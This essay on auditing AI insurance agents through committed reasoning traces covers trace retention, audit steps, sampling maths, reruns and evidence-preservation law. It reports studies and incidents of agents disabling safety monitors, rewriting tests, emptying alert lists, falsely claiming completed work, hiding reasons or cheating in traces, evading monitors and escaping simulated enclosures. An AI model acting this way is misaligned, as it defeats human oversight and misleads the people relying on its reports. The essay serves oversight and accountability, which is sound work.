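For a denied or reduced claim, the insurer should keep the trace, the inputs, the nonce and the key for six months after the homeowner's deadline to sue, to allow for complaints that arrive late or go to the wrong office. Home insurance policies often allow a year or two to sue, while general contract law may allow several years more. If the deadline is two years after the denial, the insurer would keep the record for 30 months. At 2,000 claims a day, the traces would take up about 365 GB and cost around $7 a month to store.

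Keeping the traces forever would cost little more, but the insurer would be holding guesses about people's finances and health long after those guesses were useful, and it would struggle to justify that in Europe. Six months would be too short for this homeowner, and 12 months would leave only four months to spare.

Claims that the insurer paid in full rarely end in court, so keeping their traces for a year is probably enough for most of them. The insurer should still keep a random sample for the full 30 months, so that an auditor who suspects that a payout target influenced the agent can compare denied claims with similar ones it paid.

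The insurer should set the deletion date when it creates the record and include that date in the commitment. Deletion on schedule is then routine, but the insurer should have to explain any earlier deletion. A complaint should automatically suspend deletion. The schedule must also allow for court orders to keep records that a company would normally delete, such as the order a US court gave OpenAI in 2025. The escrow company should be able to suspend deletion without the insurer's permission, because the homeowner may complain to a regulator first and the insurer may be slow to pass the complaint on.

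## Checking a later explanation against the committed trace

Anyone who has read a trace can write an explanation to fit it. The auditor should therefore get the insurer's explanation in writing before anyone decrypts the homeowner's trace. The audit would go like this:

1. The insurer writes down its full explanation for the denial, and answers the question "Did anything else play a part?"
2. The auditor dates both answers and sends a copy to the homeowner, so that the insurer can't revise them.
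3. The key holders release the trace and the nonce, and the auditor checks that they match the published commitment.
4. The auditor splits the explanation into separate claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
5. Two reviewers, working separately, mark each claim as supported, contradicted or absent, and copy out the passage they relied on.
6. The reviewers read through the trace again and list any reasons that the explanation leaves out.
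7. The auditor reports the marks, the omissions and every point on which the reviewers disagreed.

Finalizing the explanation before comparing it with the trace works best when the insurer rents its model and can't read the trace. An insurer that runs its own model may have read the trace already. If it has, its explanation will probably contain few contradictions, so the auditor should concentrate on what the explanation leaves out.

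Auditors need to check claims about what the agent did against the record of its tool calls. Claims about why it did something can usually be checked only against the trace. If an explanation contradicts either one, auditors should treat that as a mismatch and not as evidence of intent to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026), which studies agents that falsely report finishing a task, treats those reports the same way.

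### The insurance claim, line by line

Suppose the insurer's explanation for denying the $18,000 claim contains the first four statements below, and the insurer answers "no" when the auditor asks whether anything else influenced the decision.

| The insurer's claim | Mark | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| The policy excludes slow leaks | Supported | The trace quotes the exclusion |
| The plumber found that the pipe had leaked for weeks | Supported | The trace and the plumber's report agree |
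| The agent examined all ten photographs | Contradicted | The agent opened four |
| A supervisor approved the denial | Absent | The trace doesn't mention it, so the auditor checks the approvals |
| Nothing else played a part | Disputed | The trace says "payout target noted" |

Only the sentence about the photographs is plainly false, and it hardly matters because all ten photographs show the same wet ceiling and the exclusion depends on the plumber's report. The insurer could look at the other six photographs in a minute and reach the same decision.

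The payout target would matter even if every other sentence were true. The homeowner can dispute the exclusion or hire another plumber, but can't object to a target without knowing it exists. The same target may have affected thousands of other claims. An auditor who only counted false sentences would report one small error, and the insurer could have avoided even that by not mentioning the photographs.

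### When an omission matters

The insurer can fairly reply that an honest summary always leaves things out. The trace might run to two pages, most of it of no interest to anyone. If every omission counted against the insurer, it would send homeowners the whole trace, which few of them would read.

The auditor therefore needs a test for which omissions are material. A reasonable test is whether the omitted fact counted for or against the decision, and whether knowing it would have given the homeowner a reason to act differently, such as by complaining or getting a second report. If the agent considered a flood exclusion and dropped it, the insurer can leave that out. If the agent found the plumber's report ambiguous and guessed at its meaning, the insurer should say so, because the homeowner could ask the plumber to clarify it.

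The payout target easily passes the second part of the test. The first part is harder to judge, because "noted" could mean that the agent weighed the target or only saw it. An experiment can help. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes one factor in a model's prompt, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. The auditor could run the homeowner's claim 200 times with the target in the instructions and 200 times without it. If the agent denies the claim 180 times with the target and 120 times without it, the omission is material, whatever "noted" meant. If it denies the claim about 180 times in both cases, the target probably made little difference, though 400 runs could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points.

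If nobody can rerun the claim, the auditor should treat the mention as enough, since the insurer chose to put the target in the instructions. It is also fairer to write down the test before opening the trace, because a determined reader can find something suspicious in almost any two pages of reasoning.

### How often later explanations go wrong

OpenAI disclosed two incidents in October 2026 that show why the auditor has to look for omissions as well as false claims. In the first, which ABC News dates to October 3, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from employee feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes what followed. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent at first decided that the rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts. It then decided that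 the rule did cover them, and a second agent working under it emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, and a reviewer checking that statement alone would probably have passed it.

In the second incident, an agent removed a program's monitoring and then denied doing so. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. The first agent handed the job to a subordinate agent with a looser instruction, to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying, and both took this as permission to drop the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. The first agent then told the user that the work was done and didn't mention the monitor. It made the false statement only when the user asked directly, which is a good reason to ask the insurer whether anything else played a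 part.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring, so someone reading their reasoning would probably have noticed what the reports left out.

Two incidents can't show how common this is. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, 679 cases, or 10.3%, involved an agent misstating what it had done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured it directly. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, and used the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete reviews:

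- 52.8% came with a false claim that the review was complete
- 27.5% came with no mention of the gap
- 19.6% came with an admission

The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates are probably lower for routine work. Agents that made the false claims missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

Explanations of why a model did something may be even less reliable. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 downloadable models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, the trace contained words related to the hint but the visible answer didn't. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. This is encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that traces often contain what answers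 omit. However, Young detected mentions by searching for words such as "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear by chance in a long trace. The study also didn't ask the models to explain themselves.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason into a model's trace, for example that it should leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because pseudoscientists had misused his name. Then they asked the model why Einstein was missing. The three models disclosed plausible reasons like this one 14.2% to 70.9% of the time, and outrageous reasons, such as hating humans, 1.0% to 17.9% of the time. They often invented a respectable reason instead, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the model had kept Einstein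 on the list. Still, the models were much less likely to disclose the outrageous reasons, which are the ones an auditor cares about most.

Agents can still misreport their actions when given an accurate record of them. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studied agents that took an action without permission, asked for permission afterwards, and then reported that they had been unable to take the action. Inserting the true activity log before the agent wrote its report only lowered the share of false reports from 80% to 71%.

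A model's later explanation is decent evidence about its decision, but the auditor still has to check it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from 18 models helped predict how those models would behave, and helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model has no access to the processes that generate its outputs, so its explanations are unlikely to be real introspection.

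### AI reviewers

An insurer that handles 2,000 claims a day can't pay two people to read every trace, so AI models will do much of the reviewing. They are fairly good at comparing a report with a log. Fayyazi and colleagues used an AI judge that caught 86 to 87% of the false reports, and about 90% of the reports it called false were false.

Reasons are harder to judge, and automatic methods can disagree about them. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to measure how many of the same 10,276 traces acknowledged a hint. The result was 74.4% with a word search, 82.6% with a word search backed by three AI models, and 69.7% with a single Claude model. The widest gap was for hints that appealed to a professor's authority. The combined method counted 883 of these traces as acknowledging the hint when Claude didn't, and the opposite happened only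 twice. Young attributes the disagreement to some methods looking for a mention of the hint while Claude looked for reliance on it.

Two reviewers could easily disagree about "payout target noted" in the same way. Each should answer separately whether the trace mentions the target and whether it treats the target as a reason. The auditor should report any disagreement rather than settle it by a vote, because the wording is ambiguous.

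Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to the auditor's task. Each model disagreed with the majority answer from 100 people on 28 to 36% of the items. The nine tended to make the same mistakes, so their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

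Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time on one set of examples, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical mistakes. On a second set, their average accuracy fell to 71%.

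The reviewer may also share the faults of the model it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. If the insurer's agent treated a payout target as a normal consideration, a reviewer built on a similar model might well do the same.

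Something like this happened in the Hugging Face investigation. An agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. According to Wijk and colleagues, the AI reviewer's account didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have made the submission sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

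The auditor should therefore use a reviewer from a different developer, and preferably have a person read some of the same traces. Hossain and colleagues also recommend measuring AI judges' errors on a small set of trusted examples. To do this without exposing any real homeowner's data, an insurance auditor could invent 200 claims, plant false statements and omissions in some of the explanations, and see which ones the reviewer catches.

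### What a flag is worth

Even a good reviewer produces mostly false alarms if few explanations are false. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 explanations and 5% of them, or 50, are false. The reviewer flags 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones:

50 × 0.80 = 40 correct flags
950 × 0.10 = 95 false alarms

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%, so an insurer accused because of one flag has most likely told the truth. The reviewer also misses 10 false explanations among the 865 it doesn't flag. The flags are still useful for deciding what a person should read first, because a flagged explanation is about six times as likely to be false as one picked at random.

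This is compatible with the 90% that Fayyazi and colleagues measured, because that figure depends on what share of the reports in their test were false. If half were false, their judge wrongly flagged about 10% of the true reports. In an archive where only 5% of explanations are false, about a third of the judge's flags would be correct.

A second AI reviewer helps a lot only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose both have the same error rates and the auditor acts only when both flag an explanation. About 77% of these joint flags are correct if the reviewers' errors are independent, but only about 39% are correct if the errors have a correlation of 0.56.

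### Opening a random sample

An auditor who wants to know whether an insurer's explanations are generally honest doesn't need to open every trace. If a share p of the explanations is false and the auditor opens n traces at random, the chance of including at least one false explanation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of explanations that are false | Openings for a 95% chance | Openings for a 99% chance |
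|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

These numbers assume that the reviewer recognises every false explanation it sees. If it recognises only 80% of them, it needs 74 openings instead of 59 for a 95% chance of catching at least one when 5% of explanations are false. The size of the archive barely affects these numbers unless the archive is very small.

Opening only 74 traces is very good for privacy. The insurer handles 2,000 claims a day, or 730,000 a year, so this would expose about one homeowner in 10,000. Opening every trace would show the auditor every guess the agent made about anyone's health or money. With the error rates in the earlier example, it would also produce nearly 100,000 flags, most of them wrong, and somebody would have to reread those traces to find out which flags were wrong.

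The insurer must not be able to predict which traces the auditor will choose. The auditor can wait until the insurer has published its commitments and sent its denial letters, then use a new public random number to pick the claims. The letters serve as explanations that the insurer can no longer change. If the insurer can't open one of the chosen commitments, the auditor should record a failure rather than pick another claim, because otherwise the insurer could discard the worst traces.

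A clean sample doesn't prove that every explanation is honest. If the auditor opens 59 traces and finds nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the explanations are false, but 4% of 730,000 would still be 29,200 people. To have a 95% chance of finding deception that affects one claim in 10,000, they would need to open about 30,000 traces. It makes sense to sample large denied claims more heavily, since the insurer gains most from those. The homeowner with the $18,000 claim will probably never be sampled, so they need a right to have their trace opened.

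## How much of the model's reasoning the trace contains

When the key holders open the homeowner's trace, everyone can read what the agent wrote before it denied the claim, but they still don't know how much of the agent's reasoning that text contains. The trace is very informative for tasks that are too long for a model to do without writing its reasoning down, but denying an insurance claim probably isn't such a task.

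### Why models write at all

A language model generates text one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. A calculation with too many consecutive steps won't fit into one pass, but the model can write down an intermediate result and read it when choosing the next token. It usually needs to write down intermediate steps to plan twenty moves ahead in a puzzle, but not to recognise that a plumber's report describes a slow leak.

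OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using tasks that do require written reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to fix some software while secretly solving a maths problem, and to hide the answer in its code. Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve problems like these. A monitor that saw both the trace and the actions detected the maths every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning in innocent-looking text.

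But the range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is growing quickly. For the same system card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made models immediately answer competition maths problems, each rated by how long it takes a person. Astra solved about half of the problems rated at 30.9 minutes, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached that rate only on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. AISI's December figures are about 40 minutes for Astra and at most six for the models it had tested before, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

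A claims handler could probably decide the homeowner's claim in half an hour. Time spent on maths isn't directly comparable to time spent on insurance work, but a model like Astra may not need to write much before denying an $18,000 claim. A payout target can influence the decision with even less reasoning, because it doesn't have to be a step in any argument. It can just make the model slightly more likely to choose the word "deny".

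Some designs let a model do more computation before it writes each token. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times per token, so 100 layers used four times allow 400 consecutive steps. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that Astra works this way, which OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's models and found that reasoning without text also improves as a model gets better at predicting text in general. They expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

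### Readable traces that mislead

Researchers knew early on that a trace can leave out what drove the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 which found that traces omit influences on the answer, contain after-the-fact justifications for decisions and leave out cheating. In one of them, Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces usually left out a planted hint. The models in those studies are now old, but researchers still use the basic method of changing one thing in the prompt and checking whether the change appears in the trace.

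OpenAI's tests of Astra include a case much like the homeowner's. In a set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. Most of Astra's other weaknesses in these tests shrank when it wrote longer traces, but this one didn't. If a payout target influences an agent in the same way, the homeowner's lawyer would find two sensible pages about the exclusion and no sign of the target's influence.

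Surprisingly, Astra's final answers to the same health questions acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Young's experiments with downloadable models had suggested that traces usually reveal more than final answers do. An auditor shouldn't rely on that pattern for newer models, and should also check the denial letter for admissions missing from the trace.

To find out whether the written argument affected the result, Davies and Bearman also recommend deleting part of it, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the result changes. If the agent denies the claim just as often without its paragraph on the exclusion, it probably didn't need that paragraph. To look for hidden codes, they recommend rewording the trace without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording contained information that a reader couldn't see. No single test catches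 every kind of failure, so a good score on one is only mildly reassuring.

Hidden codes seem to be a minor worry for now, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of them in Astra. Vague wording is a more immediate problem. When Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it often described the workaround as normal code modularisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. An AI insurance agent might similarly write "keep the file consistent with portfolio guidance" when it means the payout target.

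AISI found that people can generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but that it is more compressed than before and contains more phrases with no clear meaning. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI itself has published plain-language interpretations beside raw reasoning in a report on misbehaving agents. A court might also need an interpretation, and each side could easily hire an expert who offers a different one.

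### What developers have disclosed about current models

OpenAI measures monitorability by having a second model answer questions about what Astra did, using the trace, the actions or both. With the trace alone, the second model did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap came from short traces that left out the evidence, including some that were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote longer traces.

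The insurer can act on this, because an operator can usually set a model's reasoning effort. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. The extra cost seems worthwhile for claims decisions.

Astra can also control what it writes in its trace on request, more than earlier models could. OpenAI gave models instructions about the trace itself, such as avoiding certain words. In traces of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed only 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 just 1.7%. When asked to think about anything except the question in front of it, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor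 was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful attacks came with none.

These are mostly tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave. OpenAI's main reason for releasing Astra anyway is that it received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations based on 54,218 real tasks. But a monitor assigned those flags, so the drop could be partly because Astra is harder to monitor.

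The decline has continued with Astra's November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model evades trace monitoring even better than Astra in some tests.

Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models, according to Davies and Bearman, but the changes it reports are smaller. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes "slightly increased" control over the trace compared with an earlier Mythos model, and only with the best prompt Anthropic tried. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models.

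Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models. It also says that, after accounting for trace length, Argon is no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its trace. However, Google doesn't systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports, so the comparison doesn't cover faithfulness, which matters most to the homeowner.

AISI has tested models from several developers before release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in May.

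### The five conditions for monitoring a trace

Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe trace monitoring as requiring five conditions. Committing to a trace makes some of these conditions easier to check, but it doesn't make any of them true.

| Condition | How it can fail | What a commitment adds |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and complex reasoning needs it | The model reasons without text | Nothing, since an empty trace can have a valid commitment |
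| People can read it | The model drifts into shorthand | The exact words survive for experts to interpret |
| It reflects the computation | The model justifies a decision it has already made | Researchers can test the original text |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor misses it or believes an excuse | A better monitor can read the same trace years later |
| The trace adds something to the record of actions | The trace is too thin, or the actions are enough | Nothing |

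Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about each condition. All three fully report how much a trace adds to a monitor's performance, but only partly report on the other conditions. Most of the results come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat. If a developer committed to its test traces before scoring them, an outsider with access to them could later confirm that they were the ones behind the published score.

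The last condition holds strongly in the homeowner's case, because a denial letter looks the same whether the agent relied on the exclusion or on the target. By contrast, OpenAI found that highly destructive actions usually look bad enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the reasoning trace. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, as it is here.

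Records of actions are not a safe substitute either. 凤凰网 reports that AISI asked models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs.

### Why an incriminating trace counts for more than an innocent one

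Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the payout target swayed the agent, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The trace should change those odds according to its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (how often such a trace appears when the target sways the agent) / (how often it appears when it doesn't)

Nobody has measured this for insurance claims, but Anwar and colleagues provide figures for a small model that sometimes cheated on programming problems. It wrote code that passed the tests it could see and failed the hidden ones. A monitor read only the traces. In a version of the model with fairly open traces, the monitor flagged 37.4% of the cheating solutions and 3.9% of the others:

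flagged: 37.4 / 3.9 = 9.6
not flagged: 62.6 / 96.1 = 0.65

In a version that had learned to conceal its cheating, the monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the others. If insurance traces behaved like these, the auditor's 20% would change as follows:

| Version of the model | Trace | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly open | Flagged | 9.6 | 71% |
| Fairly open | Not flagged | 0.65 | 14% |
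| Concealing | Flagged | 0.48 | 11% |
| Concealing | Not flagged | 1.02 | 20% |

With the fairly open version, an incriminating trace raises the estimate by 51 points and an innocent one lowers it by six, because a model with nothing to hide rarely writes something incriminating, while a model with a bad reason often leaves it out of the trace. With the concealing version, an innocent trace doesn't lower the estimate at all. A flag lowers it slightly, but flags on that version are too rare for this result to be reliable.

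An innocent trace can be good evidence. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a test deliberately and hide this from a monitor, the monitor caught it nearly 100% of the time. If we take that as 99% and assume the monitor also flags 4% of honest traces, an innocent trace would have cut the auditor's estimate from 20% to about 0.3%. In the same test, the monitor caught Astra less than 11% of the time, and at 11% an innocent trace would lower the estimate only to 19%. Innocent traces were therefore once quite good evidence but are becoming worse, and a company that cites one in its defence should have to show how often its model's traces reveal bad reasons when the model has them.

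A large number of traces with nothing incriminating in them doesn't help much either, because the omissions may share a cause. If the model has a habit of not writing about its instructions, traces from 10,000 denials in which an insurer's agent never mentioned the target are hardly better evidence than one. They would be much stronger evidence if each trace were an independent chance for the target to be mentioned.

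### Reasons the agent considered and rejected

An agent that writes "there is a payout target, but it must not affect this claim" has mentioned a bad reason and rejected it, as the homeowner would want. Monitors have mistakenly treated such traces as incriminating. In OpenAI's coding tests, the monitor wrongly flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for suspected cheating because the model's traces described tricks it had tried and then removed.

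But a model can write down a rule and still break it. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, every one of the riskier runs AISI examined included reasoning by Astra about what it was allowed to attack, but Astra still often attacked targets that were out of bounds.

Some invented numbers show how the auditor could handle this:

| What the trace does with the target | When the target sways the agent | When it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
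|---|---|---|---|
| Treats it as a reason | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| Mentions it and rejects it | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Doesn't mention it | 40% | 66% | 0.61 |

On these numbers, a trace in which the model rejects the target is mildly reassuring, about as much as one that doesn't mention it. An auditor who only searched for the word "target" would combine the first two rows and get 60% against 34%, a ratio of only 1.8. Mixing the incriminating traces with the innocent ones in this way would lose nearly all of their value as evidence.

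"Payout target noted" doesn't clearly belong in any row of the table. If a programmer used a trick, the auditor can at least check whether it is still in the finished code. A denied claim leaves nothing similar to inspect, so the auditor has to run the claim again.

### Running the claim again without the target

A useful rerun needs more than the trace. Somebody has to have kept:

- the model's weights, or continued access to exactly the same version
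- every input, including the agent's instructions and whatever its tools returned
- the settings, such as how much randomness the model used in choosing words and how much effort it put into reasoning
- the software that connected the model to its tools

The weights are the item most likely to be missing. When OpenAI locked away the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, investigators lost the chance to test its agents' stated motives. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which costs about $20 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping the weights secure and loading them onto expensive chips on request are more of a burden, but a developer could reasonably promise to do both for the 30 months that the insurer keeps its records.

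OpenAI's simulations show that rerunning stored cases works on a large scale. For each of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had the new model generate the next turn, while another model imitated the tools. A judge shown the original and Astra's version picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

For the 200 runs of the homeowner's claim without the payout target, the auditor should replace the target with a harmless line of similar length, such as a target for answering letters promptly. Deleting the target would shorten the instructions, which might itself change the results slightly.

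If the agent denies the claim in 180 of the 200 runs with the target and 120 of the 200 without it, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The target may not have changed the outcome of this particular claim. Of every 100 runs, 90 end in denial with the target and 60 without it, so the target must have changed the outcome in at least 30 of the 90 denials. It can't have done so in more than 40, because only 40 runs end in payment without it. The chance that this homeowner would have been paid without the target is therefore between 33% and 44%. The insurer could truthfully say that it would probably have denied the claim anyway, even if a regulator looking at 1,000 similar claims correctly found that the target had caused about 300 denials.

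The same runs can test whether the traces are faithful. Suppose only 30 of the 200 traces from runs with the target in the instructions mention it, and all 30 end in denial. That leaves 150 denials whose traces don't mention the target. If the target had no effect on those runs, at least 150 of the runs without it should also have ended in denial, but only 120 did. So in about 30 of those 150 denials, or one in five, the target changed the decision and the trace didn't mention it. This gives the auditor a measured omission rate for this agent on this claim, which is far more useful than a general score from a system card.

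The auditor could also keep the original instructions, delete only the words "payout target noted" from the trace, and let the agent continue from there. If removing the instruction lowers the number of denials but removing the words doesn't, the target was affecting denials without relying on those words. On a rented model, only the developer can run this version of the test.

Reruns could favour the insurer, because an agent that suspects it is in a test may behave better than it did with a real customer. Astra's reasoning showed such suspicions in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The auditor can set aside runs in which the agent writes that it is probably in a test, but the agent may suspect a test without writing so, just as it may weigh a payout target without mentioning it. The auditor should therefore take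 seriously any effect the reruns show, but check that the agent treated them as real work before concluding that there is no effect.

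## The duty to preserve evidence and the penalty for losing it

An auditor can read or rerun the homeowner's claim only if somebody has kept the records. If the insurer has lost the trace, the homeowner has to ask a court for a remedy, and courts have handled such requests for about three hundred years.

The classic case is *Armory v. Delamirie*, from 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was worth. The apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The goldsmith offered three halfpence, but the boy refused and asked for the jewel back, and the apprentice returned the empty setting. The boy couldn't prove what the stones were worth because he no longer had them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should value it as if it had held the finest stones that would fit.

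Lawyers now call this an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have produced it. There are two reasons to draw one. First, the goldsmith probably held the stones back because they were valuable, so the refusal to produce them was evidence of their value. Second, the law has to deter people from hiding evidence, and the goldsmith would have gained by hiding the stones if the jury had assumed they were cheap glass.

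Both reasons apply when somebody destroys evidence on purpose, but only one applies when the loss is an accident. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the payout target swayed the insurer's agent. If a manager reads the trace and then deletes it, and managers are ten times as likely to do this when the target did sway the agent, the judge's estimate should rise to 71%. If a program deletes every trace after 30 days, the deletion is equally likely whether or not the target swayed the agent, so the estimate should stay at 20%. A judge who draws the inference anyway does so to make companies more careful or to compensate the homeowner.

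In 2002 a federal appeals court in New York held in *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge Financial* that a jury could draw an adverse inference even from a negligent loss of evidence, because each side should bear the risk of its own carelessness. Joseph (2015) reports in *Rule 37(e)* that at least three other federal appeals courts had also concluded that negligence could be enough. Other courts disagreed, and in 2015 a new federal rule established that negligence was not enough.

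### Federal Rule 37(e), step by step

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party has lost. The committee that drafted it explained each step in a note, which the blog e-Discovery Team reproduces. A court first has to find four things:

1. The party had a duty to preserve the information because it was in a lawsuit or should have expected one.
2. The information is gone.
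3. It is gone because the party didn't take reasonable steps to keep it.
4. Nobody can restore or replace it through discovery, the process in which each side gets evidence from the other.

The rule helps the homeowner only if all four of these are present. A court that then finds prejudice, meaning that the loss hurt the other side's case, can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion or barring the insurer from using a document that the trace might have contradicted. If the court also finds that the party that lost the information intended to deprive its opponent of it, the court can presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

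Steps to preserve evidence can be reasonable without being perfect. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* describes how a court refused sanctions because Medtronic's efforts, though flawed, were good enough. The court contrasted Medtronic with an earlier defendant, whose chief information officer had testified that one purpose of its retention policy was to destroy "bad emails". So an insurer's reason for choosing a 30-day retention limit may matter more than its length.

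At the replacement step, the insurer might offer to run the homeowner's claim again and hand over the new trace as a substitute. A court should reject this, because the new trace would not show what the agent wrote on the day of the denial. If the developer still has a copy of the original, though, that copy can replace the lost trace, and the court has no reason to impose a penalty.

Prejudice is hard to prove when nobody can read the lost text. The committee let judges decide which side has to prove it, because it may be unfair to make the homeowner describe a document that only the insurer ever had. The homeowner's best argument would be that the trace was the only direct record of the agent's stated reasons.

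Intent is the hardest finding to get. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, explains that it depends on why a party destroyed the information, not just on whether the deletion was deliberate. Courts usually infer the reason from the timing, the method, what the party chose to keep and whether it has a believable explanation. One appeals court upheld a finding of intent where a company made no effort to save phone data until at least seven months after telling staff to preserve evidence. In another case, a judge refused to find intent because inattention was "just as likely" as a bad motive.

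Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) reports that a federal court found an insurer had intentionally failed to preserve emails and underwriting records in a dispute over coverage for opioid lawsuits. The court ordered an adverse inference instruction and made the insurer pay the policyholder's related legal costs, but let it keep its defences.

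The committee justified requiring intent by the evidential reason for the inference. Information that a party loses through carelessness could have helped either side, so assuming it was unfavorable to that party might "tip the balance at trial in ways the lost information never would have". The committee also worried that companies were spending too much on keeping everything because they feared severe sanctions. That worry is much less convincing for reasoning traces, which cost little to store, but a careless deletion is still poor evidence of a payout target's influence.

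The rule doesn't apply to paper. If a clerk carelessly shredded a printout that was the only surviving copy of the trace, a court that had followed *Residential Funding* could still draw an adverse inference, but it couldn't if the clerk had carelessly deleted an electronic file instead.

### New York and Delaware

The homeowner may not be able to use the federal rule. Federal courts generally hear an ordinary contract dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and this one involves about $18,000. The homeowner would usually have to sue in a state court, and states have their own rules. A thousand homeowners suing together over the same payout target could probably go to federal court.

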